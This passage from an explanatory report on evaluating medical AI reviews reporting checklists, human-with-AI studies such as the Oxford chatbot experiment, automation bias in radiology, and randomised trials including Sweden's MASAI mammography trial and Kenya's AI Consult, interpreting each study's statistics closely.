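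Readers can judge such a study only if it describes its patients, its definitions and its handling of missing data. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is the standard checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model, whether it uses traditional statistics or machine learning. Both of the large 2026 studies of Epic's second version followed it, but many other studies do not. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* reviewed 19 prospective studies and found that none fully met the checklist's criteria. The checklist covers reporting, not quality, so a study can follow it fully and still show that the model is poor.

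Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a model locally before using it, then monitoring it and updating it when its calibration worsens. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025), McCradden, London and colleagues also argue for local evaluation, and they have set up an international collaboration, CANAIRI, to promote it. A silent trial is a practical way for a large hospital to evaluate a model locally. It shows which threshold suits the hospital's own patients and how many alerts its staff would receive.

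Small hospitals have more difficulty testing a model because a common rule of thumb calls for at least 100 to 200 patients with the condition. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly serve rural areas. In five and a half months, they had 102 sepsis cases between them under the broadest of the three definitions, but only 31 under the Adult Sepsis Event definition. At that rate, they would need about a year and a half to reach 100. They could pool their data with similar hospitals nearby, but a model's performance can differ even between neighbouring hospitals, as it did in the network whose AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

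## Studies of people using the model

A silent trial cannot show what clinicians would do with a model's output. To find out, investigators have to give the output to its intended users and measure what they decide.

### Why the accuracy of the pair cannot be calculated

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, and a model diagnoses 90 correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right about 72 patients, only the model is right about 18, only the doctor is right about 8, and both are wrong about 2. The doctor's score with the model's help depends on the 26 patients whom only the doctor or only the model diagnoses correctly.

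| What the doctor does in those 26 cases | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always recognises the right answer | 98 |
| Always follows the model | 90 |
| Follows the model half the time, at random | 85 |
| Never follows the model | 80 |
| Always picks the wrong answer | 72 |

The range is narrower if the doctor and the model tend to make the same mistakes. If the doctor also misdiagnoses all ten patients whom the model gets wrong, the best possible score is 90. Separate accuracy tests don't measure how far the errors overlap or how well the doctor chooses between two answers.

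In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) suggests that how well doctors can choose which AI output to accept depends on how hard the output is to check. A radiologist can look at a spot that software marks on a scan, but checking a diagnosis proposed by a language model takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. No study in the review tested this hypothesis directly.

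The calculation also assumes that the model receives the same information whoever uses it. That is roughly true of software that reads X-rays, but a chatbot's answer depends on what the user types.

### Three ways to test people with a model

In a reader study, clinicians judge the same set of cases with and without AI. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, Dang, Chazard and colleagues (2022) had 12 radiologists read 314 mammograms in two sessions four weeks apart, to give them time to forget the images. Comparing each radiologist's own readings with and without AI removes the effect of differences in skill between readers. But if everyone reads without AI first, any improvement in the second session could come from practice.

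Reader studies usually include a much higher proportion of patients with disease than clinics see, because readers would otherwise need to read thousands of images to see enough cases. In the set used in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half the women had cancer. In ordinary Swedish screening, radiologists find it in about five women in 1,000. A radiologist who comes to expect cancer in every second image may read differently from one who expects it a few times a month.

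In randomised vignette studies, investigators give participants written cases, assign some to use the model and others to work without it, and compare their answers. This design suits language models because participants can write out a diagnosis, their reasons and a plan.

In first-use studies, a small number of clinicians or patients use a model in a working clinic, often with a specialist checking its output. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports one such study in a primary care clinic. These studies are too small to measure rare harms, but they can reveal practical problems that tests on stored cases would miss.

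### The Oxford experiment

The best-known test of chatbots with members of the public is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised vignette study from the University of Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves in everyday medical situations. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema.

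Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, choosing among five options that ranged from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site.

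Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. They chose a course of action and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Naming one condition on the doctors' list was enough to count as correct.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

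The control group did better at naming conditions than the chatbot users. Its odds of success were 1.76 times as high, so if the chatbot users succeeded in about a third of cases, the control group succeeded in just under half. The groups did not differ measurably in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all responses were right, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

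Knowing where to go for care matters more to a patient than naming the disease, but the models were less accurate at it. A participant who gave the model every detail and followed its advice exactly would still have made the wrong choice more than 40% of the time.

### Where the conversations broke down

Bean and colleagues saved the conversations, so they could see how much was lost at each stage.

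| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Much of the loss came before the models gave any advice, because participants left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. One person with gallstones, for instance, did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of the 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

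The rest of the loss came after the models had made their suggestions. Participants named a relevant condition about half as often as the models had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the correct suggestions only slightly better than chance.

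The models also made mistakes. Some gave too much weight to an unimportant detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, and in one conversation a model recommended both an incomplete American telephone number and the Australian emergency line. Two participants described symptoms of the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. One reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested that this was a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room, according to the transcript in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). It told the other participant to seek emergency care.

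This is only partly the inconsistency that Bean and colleagues describe, because the second participant had added that the headache came on suddenly, a typical sign of such a bleed. The advice to rest was dangerous even without that detail, because a doctor would have asked about it and a stiff neck with sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, the exam benchmark, covering the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. This adds to the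 doubts about the simulated patient in Microsoft's diagnosis benchmark.

The experiment is limited because its participants were not ill and received £2.25 each. People with a frightening headache might describe it more fully than people reading about one, or they might panic and describe it less well. The control group may also have had an advantage because the scenarios covered common conditions, which the NHS website explains well. Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, concluded in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". Her conclusion goes further than the evidence, which concerns three models from 2024 advising people on imaginary symptoms.

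### Tests with newer chatbots

Participants used the three models between August and October 2024. By the time the results were published in February 2026, all three were well behind the best available. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on benchmarks, but doubt that this would necessarily help users.

A better chatbot could ask for the missing symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google with 13,917 Fitbit app users who had real symptoms, randomly assigning them to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is no longer a recent model. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28% more accurate. It made no significant difference whether the chatbot followed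 the standard questions that medical students learn or chose its own.

The researchers judged accuracy using 517 people who had reported a diagnosis from a health professional. Clinicians read the same conversations and wrote their own lists of up to five diagnoses. Other clinicians, who did not know which lists came from the chatbot, found the correct diagnosis on the chatbot's list significantly more often. However, the clinicians who wrote the lists could not ask any questions themselves. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 users reported a diagnosis, and people who see a doctor may have different illnesses from those who stay at home.

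This is good evidence that an interview can recover information users would otherwise leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not the users' decisions, so it doesn't show whether users then draw the right conclusion. The Oxford participants lost about half of the correct suggestions at that stage.

Another Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested a chatbot on an easier task, helping 802 American adults prepare for a medical appointment. The chatbot collected their history and drew up questions for the doctor. A version that followed a structured workflow did better than a plain chatbot built on the same model, both in users' reports and in ratings by clinicians who did not know which version they were judging. The study did not follow the users into the appointment.

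Other recent tests used written cases instead of users, so they assess the chatbot's advice but not how people use it. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a 2025 preprint, tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The best model correctly classified 78% of the cases as needing emergency care, ordinary care or self-care. According to Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic safety in San Francisco, a 2026 test found that ChatGPT Health, a version for consumers, advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergency cases (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*). Ranji advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage.

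Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford experiment with current models. A repeat would be cheap, since the researchers have published the scenarios and the conversations. It would show whether better models have closed the gap between how models score alone and how people score when using them, or have only raised the models' own scores.

### Doctors with a language model

Doctors know which symptoms matter, so they might use a chatbot better than the public does. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* by giving 50 American physicians an hour to work on six difficult cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have seen them in training. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half only the references.

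Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final answer and the next steps, without knowing which group a physician was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The estimated difference was two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the study rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 also saved no measurable time.

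GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. This result comes from three runs through six cases, and the confidence interval for the model's lead over the physicians without it runs from 2 to 30 points, so it is limited evidence for the well-known interpretation that doctors waste good advice. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers had refined their instructions to the model over several attempts, while the physicians received no training in how to use it. Goh and colleagues did not measure why the physicians gained so little from the model. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

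Results differ with the task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a similar trial in which 92 physicians decided how to treat patients instead of diagnosing them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review. Two minutes is a lot in an appointment that may last only ten or fifteen.

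Results also differ with the user. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases of diseases such as lupus. Those with a language model got 77.5% right, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model chose the correct diagnosis and none of the others did. Someone who would usually be wrong can gain a great deal by following a model that is usually right, but an experienced doctor gains only by recognising when the model's answer is better than their own.

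Following the model works poorly when its answers are wrong or slow to arrive. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a pilot trial in which teams of students handled simulated injuries. Access to a language model made the teams neither faster nor more accurate. Students on teams with a model talked to each other less and often deferred to it. In three of the 18 scenarios, all the teams with a model chose the wrong answer.

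### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions, even when other evidence contradicts them. Investigators measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

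| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Thomas Dratsch said in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that he expected AI bias to affect less experienced radiologists, but was surprised that it also affected the most experienced, who had been practising for more than 15 years on average.

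These figures do not predict how much harm a real product would do. All the readings came with a suggestion, so the study did not measure how often the same radiologists were right without one. The system was also wrong in 30% of the test images, far more often than products in use. At that rate, inexperienced readers would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly overall. If the system were wrong in 5% of mammograms and the readers behaved the same way, they would rate about 77% correctly. However, they might check the system less carefully if it were rarely wrong.

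AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag an abnormality. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but its comparison with unaided reading makes it more convincing on this point than the study by Dratsch and colleagues.

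Experience seems to protect some readers from being misled by AI errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which carried false AI marks. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. An expert can inspect a false mark on a scan and dismiss it, which fits the idea that advice does less damage when it is easy to check.

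Training physicians to evaluate AI output critically does not seem to be enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included such training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they chose. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Physicians with the correct recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases, or about 28 points on each case with errors if the whole loss fell on those three. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

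Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an AI system or a human expert.

Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reaches its conclusions and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Sánchez is sceptical about explanations, because a persuasive one may increase trust without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones. Doctors may do better if they form their own opinion before seeing the model's output, but this too needs testing. Only studies of routine care can show whether long use of AI also makes doctors worse when they work without it.

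### Eye screening in Thai clinics

An early study of a model in working clinics found more practical problems. Google had developed a system that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, and it did very well on stored images. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of the country's about 4.5 million people with diabetes every year, but the country had only about 200 retina specialists. Nurses already took the photographs, but specialists elsewhere had to read them. The system could give an answer while the patient was still in the clinic.

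Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They did the fieldwork in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, in partnership with the health ministry, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

The system rejected photographs that were too dark or blurred, which were common in busy clinics without a properly darkened room. The nurse then had to try again or refer the patient to a specialist, even if the eye looked healthy, so patients could lose a day's work travelling to an appointment they did not need. The clinics also had to upload each photograph, and patients waited in a queue where the internet connection was slow.

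These problems did not make the model less accurate on the photographs it graded. An accuracy study would have revealed the problem of rejected images only if it counted them, and it would not have revealed the queues in either case. The remedies also had little to do with the model, since a darker room or a faster connection might help a clinic more than better software.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger Thai study, measured accuracy in 7,651 patients screened in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its recommendation on the spot, and a regional retina specialist checked every image as a safeguard. It was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy. Even with this accuracy, the clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), including people with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease.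 Thailand has very few specialists to see them, and whether the referrals were worthwhile depends on how many of these patients needed treatment and received it.

### Artificial cases and the step to real patients

Most of the experiments with doctors used written cases or selected images, which leave out much of the work of a consultation because somebody has already questioned the patient, examined them and decided what to write down. Some researchers have tried to include that work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that listened to a simulated consultation and made suggestions while the physician was still asking questions.

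Mistakes in these studies don't harm patients, and this could bias the results in either direction. A radiologist may check a suggestion less carefully because no patient is at risk, or more carefully because researchers are watching. Participants also have little time to learn how a system behaves. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who already used language models more than once a month gained about five points from GPT-4, while the others gained nothing. The estimate for regular users ranges from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 16, so practice may help a lot or not at all.

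First-use studies examine an AI decision support system when it first helps with the care of real patients, so they avoid artificial cases. For years, researchers reported these studies haphazardly. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that an international group of experts published in 2022, sets out what researchers should report. The studies come between accuracy tests and large trials, much as early drug studies check safety and dose before anyone tests whether the drug works.

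The guideline asks investigators to describe who used the system, what training they had, how it fitted into their work, and how often they followed or overruled it. They should also report errors, harms, and any changes they made to the system during the study. This is meant to reveal problems such as rejected photographs and slow connections while a developer can still fix them easily. Like TRIPOD+AI, the guideline covers how a study is reported and does not assess its quality.

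A first-use study also lets investigators decide what a later trial should compare. If users ignore most of the advice, or if the system changes every week, a large trial would be too early. Once use is stable, a randomised trial with real patients, like the one in Kenyan clinics, can test whether the advice changes their care.

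## Randomised trials in patient care

A randomised trial uses chance to decide which patients receive care with an AI system and which receive care without it. Any other differences between the two groups, called arms, are then due to chance, whether in age, illness or things nobody recorded. If one arm does better by more than chance would explain, the system is the likely cause. Comparing a hospital's death rates before and after it installs a sepsis model cannot show that the model caused a change, because the hospital may also have retrained its nurses that year or had a mild flu season.

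### Randomising patients, clinicians or clinics

Randomising individual patients requires the fewest people. It suits tasks such as reading mammograms, where staff can use the software for one image and not for the next. It works less well when clinicians learn from the software. After an AI system has reminded a doctor ten times to check a child's breathing rate, the doctor will probably check it in the eleventh child too, even if that child is in the arm without AI. This effect, called contamination, makes the system look less useful than it is. If AI would cut errors from 20% to 10%, but half of that improvement spreads to the control arm, the error rates will be 10% with AI and 15% without it, a difference of 5 percentage points instead of 10.

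Researchers can reduce contamination by randomising clinicians, so that each always works with AI or always without it. Colleagues may still pass on what they have learned. Randomising whole clinics or hospitals prevents most of that but requires more patients, because people treated in the same place tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information. The usual formula multiplies the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients in each group and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 to 1. With 90 patients per clinician, a ρ of only 0.006 increases the trial's size by about half.

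A stepped-wedge trial starts every site without the system and switches the sites over in random order. Because more sites use the system in later months, the analysis must account for other changes over the same period. One such trial at four American stroke centres tested software that checks brain scans for a blocked artery and alerts the team by phone. The software shortened the time from arrival to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes.

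A trial can also randomise the care that follows the AI's output, rather than the use of the AI. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI, software picked out women whose mammograms were clear but who seemed to be at high risk of breast cancer. According to the trial's first report, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, these were the 6.9% with the highest scores. The researchers randomly assigned 1,315 of them to have an MRI scan or not. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI arm had a cancer that was advanced or had appeared between screenings, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 in the other arm. This is good evidence that MRI helps the women the software selects, although it rests on only about 20 cases. It does not show that the software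 selects better than an older method, such as choosing women with dense breasts, because the trial did not randomise women between the two methods.

### Choosing an outcome and fixing the model

Trials often use process outcomes, such as errors or prescriptions, because they are common and quick to measure. If a system cuts errors by a fifth, from 30% of visits to 24%, a trial of about 1,700 patients has an 80% chance of detecting the change. A trial would need about 176,000 patients to have the same chance of detecting a one-fifth cut in hospital admissions, from 0.4% of patients to 0.32%. Many researchers therefore measure process outcomes and hope that patients benefit too.

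Investigators also have to decide whether the model may change during the trial. If the developer updates it halfway through, the result is an average over two versions, and neither may perform at that average. But if the version is fixed, the result strictly applies only to that version, which may be out of date by the time the trial ends. The MASAI mammography trial, for example, used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on cancers that appeared between screenings.

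CONSORT-AI, published in September 2020, adds 14 items about AI to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Under these items, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used, which input data they accepted, what errors the system made and whether others can obtain the code. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, checked 31 trials against it. The median trial reported 57% of the items, and none reported all 14. The algorithm's version was among the items most often missing, and without it, a hospital cannot tell whether the product on sale is the one in the trial.

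### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the largest completed randomised trial of AI in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI, and later excluded 19 of them from the analysis.

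In the AI arm, Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This cut the number of readings by 44%, which matters where radiologists are scarce. The radiologists also saw Transpara's output as they looked for cancers.

The danger was that a single radiologist would miss cancers that a second would have caught. But in an early analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists found more cancers with AI (6.1 per 1,000 women) than without it (5.1). In the full trial, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, a 29% increase (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). In the early analysis, 1.5% of women in each arm had false positives.

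Finding more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. They include cancers radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that developed later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

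| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18.

### Non-inferiority and the 12% headline

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it tested whether the new method was better than the old one or acceptably close to it. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, here less work for radiologists. Before such a trial starts, researchers set a margin, which *A systematic review of noninferiority margins in oncology clinical trials* defines as the point beyond which the new treatment is "unacceptably worse". In MASAI the margin was 20%, so the interval cancer rate with AI could be at most 1.2 times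 the standard rate.

The trial showed non-inferiority because the whole confidence interval was below the margin of 1.2. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. In the worst of those cases, screening 100,000 women with AI would lead to about 32 more interval cancers than double reading. Whether that risk is acceptable in return for 44% fewer readings is a value judgement, which the researchers made when they chose the margin.

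The trial does not establish a reduction in interval cancers, because the confidence interval extends well above 1. The observed 12% difference comes from about 82 interval cancers in one arm and 93 in the other. If AI made no difference, a gap this large or larger would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

Many reports nevertheless presented the 12% reduction as a finding. The program's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, did so in *MASAI RCT* (2026), as did trade press articles such as Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the reduction clinically relevant, but an expert panel noted in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the reduction was not statistically significant.

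The manufacturer also advertised 27% fewer aggressive cancers, based on 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive types with AI and 59 without. Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive only. A rough confidence interval runs from 51% fewer to 8% more, so the comparison doesn't establish a reduction either.

AI may well reduce interval cancers, and the trial's best estimate is still a 12% reduction. But if that is the true reduction, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting it. England is now recruiting for a larger trial, EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

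Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant increase, but this result is not fully independent of the others. Sensitivity was calculated as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. If AI found extra cancers that would never have caused harm, sensitivity would rise without any woman benefiting.

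In the MASAI trial, AI found about 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by an estimated 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have come to light at the next screening or later, or never. The expert panel argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is plausible because such cancers are easier to treat, but some small invasive cancers grow slowly. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

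For a screening programme like Sweden's, the trial is strong evidence that radiologists can do far fewer readings without a large increase in missed cancers. It is weaker evidence for other places because it tested one AI program with one type of mammography machine, and the radiologists had moderate to high experience. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often, so a clinic with junior staff might not get the same result.

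### AI Consult in Kenya

Two studies of AI Consult, a language model system in Kenyan clinics, show how improving the process of care may not measurably benefit patients. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care and have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In February 2024, Penda gave them a language model they could consult by pressing a button. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

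In January 2025, Penda introduced a second version, which runs in the background and checks the notes each time the clinician finishes a section. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red warning requires the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing. Penda had first tried running the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

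*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version of an AI decision support tool. The researchers came from Penda, OpenAI and the county government. Independent physicians checked the visit records for errors.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits with AI Consult for each one spared an error |
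|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that about a third of visits without AI Consult had an error in diagnosis and more than half had one in treatment, which left plenty of room for improvement. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, as the share of visits in which their first attempt set off a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

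The benefit was less clear in patients' own reports. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the apparent reduction in errors may also reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because physicians judged errors from written records and the tool prompts clinicians to write more in them. For example, a clinician who had always asked about fever but never noted it would appear to make fewer errors once the tool prompted a note.

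A randomised trial followed from April to July 2025, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled about 9,700 of their patients. They fixed both the model, the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its instructions. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice to Penda but had no part in running or analysing the trial.

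The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged each possible failure. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which arm each patient was in.

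Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the trial found no clear benefit. But when the panel rated 2,000 records, clinicians with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the note.

The failure rates appear to favour care without AI Consult, but the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The most likely reason for this discrepancy is that the two arms were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with AI Consult saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585.

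This can reverse a result. For example, treatment at clinic X might fail in 3% of patients without AI and 2.5% with it, while at clinic Y it fails in 1% without AI and 0.8% with it. If 80% of the AI patients but only 40% of the others attend clinic X, the overall failure rates are 2.2% with AI and 1.8% without, even though AI helps at both clinics.

The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but it is still uncertain, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

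### Why better notes may not have helped patients

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, a larger effect than the 2025 study made plausible. Treatment errors fell by 13% in that study. Even if every failure resulted from such an error, a 13% reduction would lower the failure rate only to about 1.7%. Detecting that would take roughly 130,000 patients, allowing for the similarity of patients who see the same clinician. The trial can therefore rule out a very large benefit but provides little evidence about a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues say small effects were hard to detect because failures were rarer than they expected, but the rate in the control arm was 2.0%, matching the 2% they had planned for.

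Serious outcomes were even rarer, with 17 patients in the control arm and 14 in the AI arm dying or being admitted to hospital. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* estimates that a study might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on such outcomes. The panel attributed no harm to the tool, but with numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed a rare harm.

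Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. About 60% of those in the trial had a fever or an infection, and diagnosing a viral cold more accurately will not shorten it. If most errors affect patients who would recover anyway, reducing errors will have little effect on the failure rate, and even a very large trial might show only a small benefit.

Two weeks of follow-up is too short to show the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes, which might prevent a stroke years later. But for AI Consult to produce that benefit, clinicians using it would have to find or treat more of these patients, and they did not. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed with AI Consult and 5.5% of those assessed without it, and started treatment in 17% and 24% of these new cases, respectively. These differences may be due to chance, but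 they give no reason to expect that longer follow-up would have shown a benefit for blood pressure.

Clinicians often didn't fully follow the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their choice was justified in only 28% of cases. Following the advice more often might therefore have helped, and the 2025 study found larger effects after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. The trial added no such encouragement, because it was meant to test ordinary use.

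Contamination probably contributed too, because clinicians in both arms worked in the same buildings and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control arm access to the tool. Many had probably also used an earlier version. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, and older automatic reminders had raised their compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A clinic with weaker supervision might gain more from the tool.

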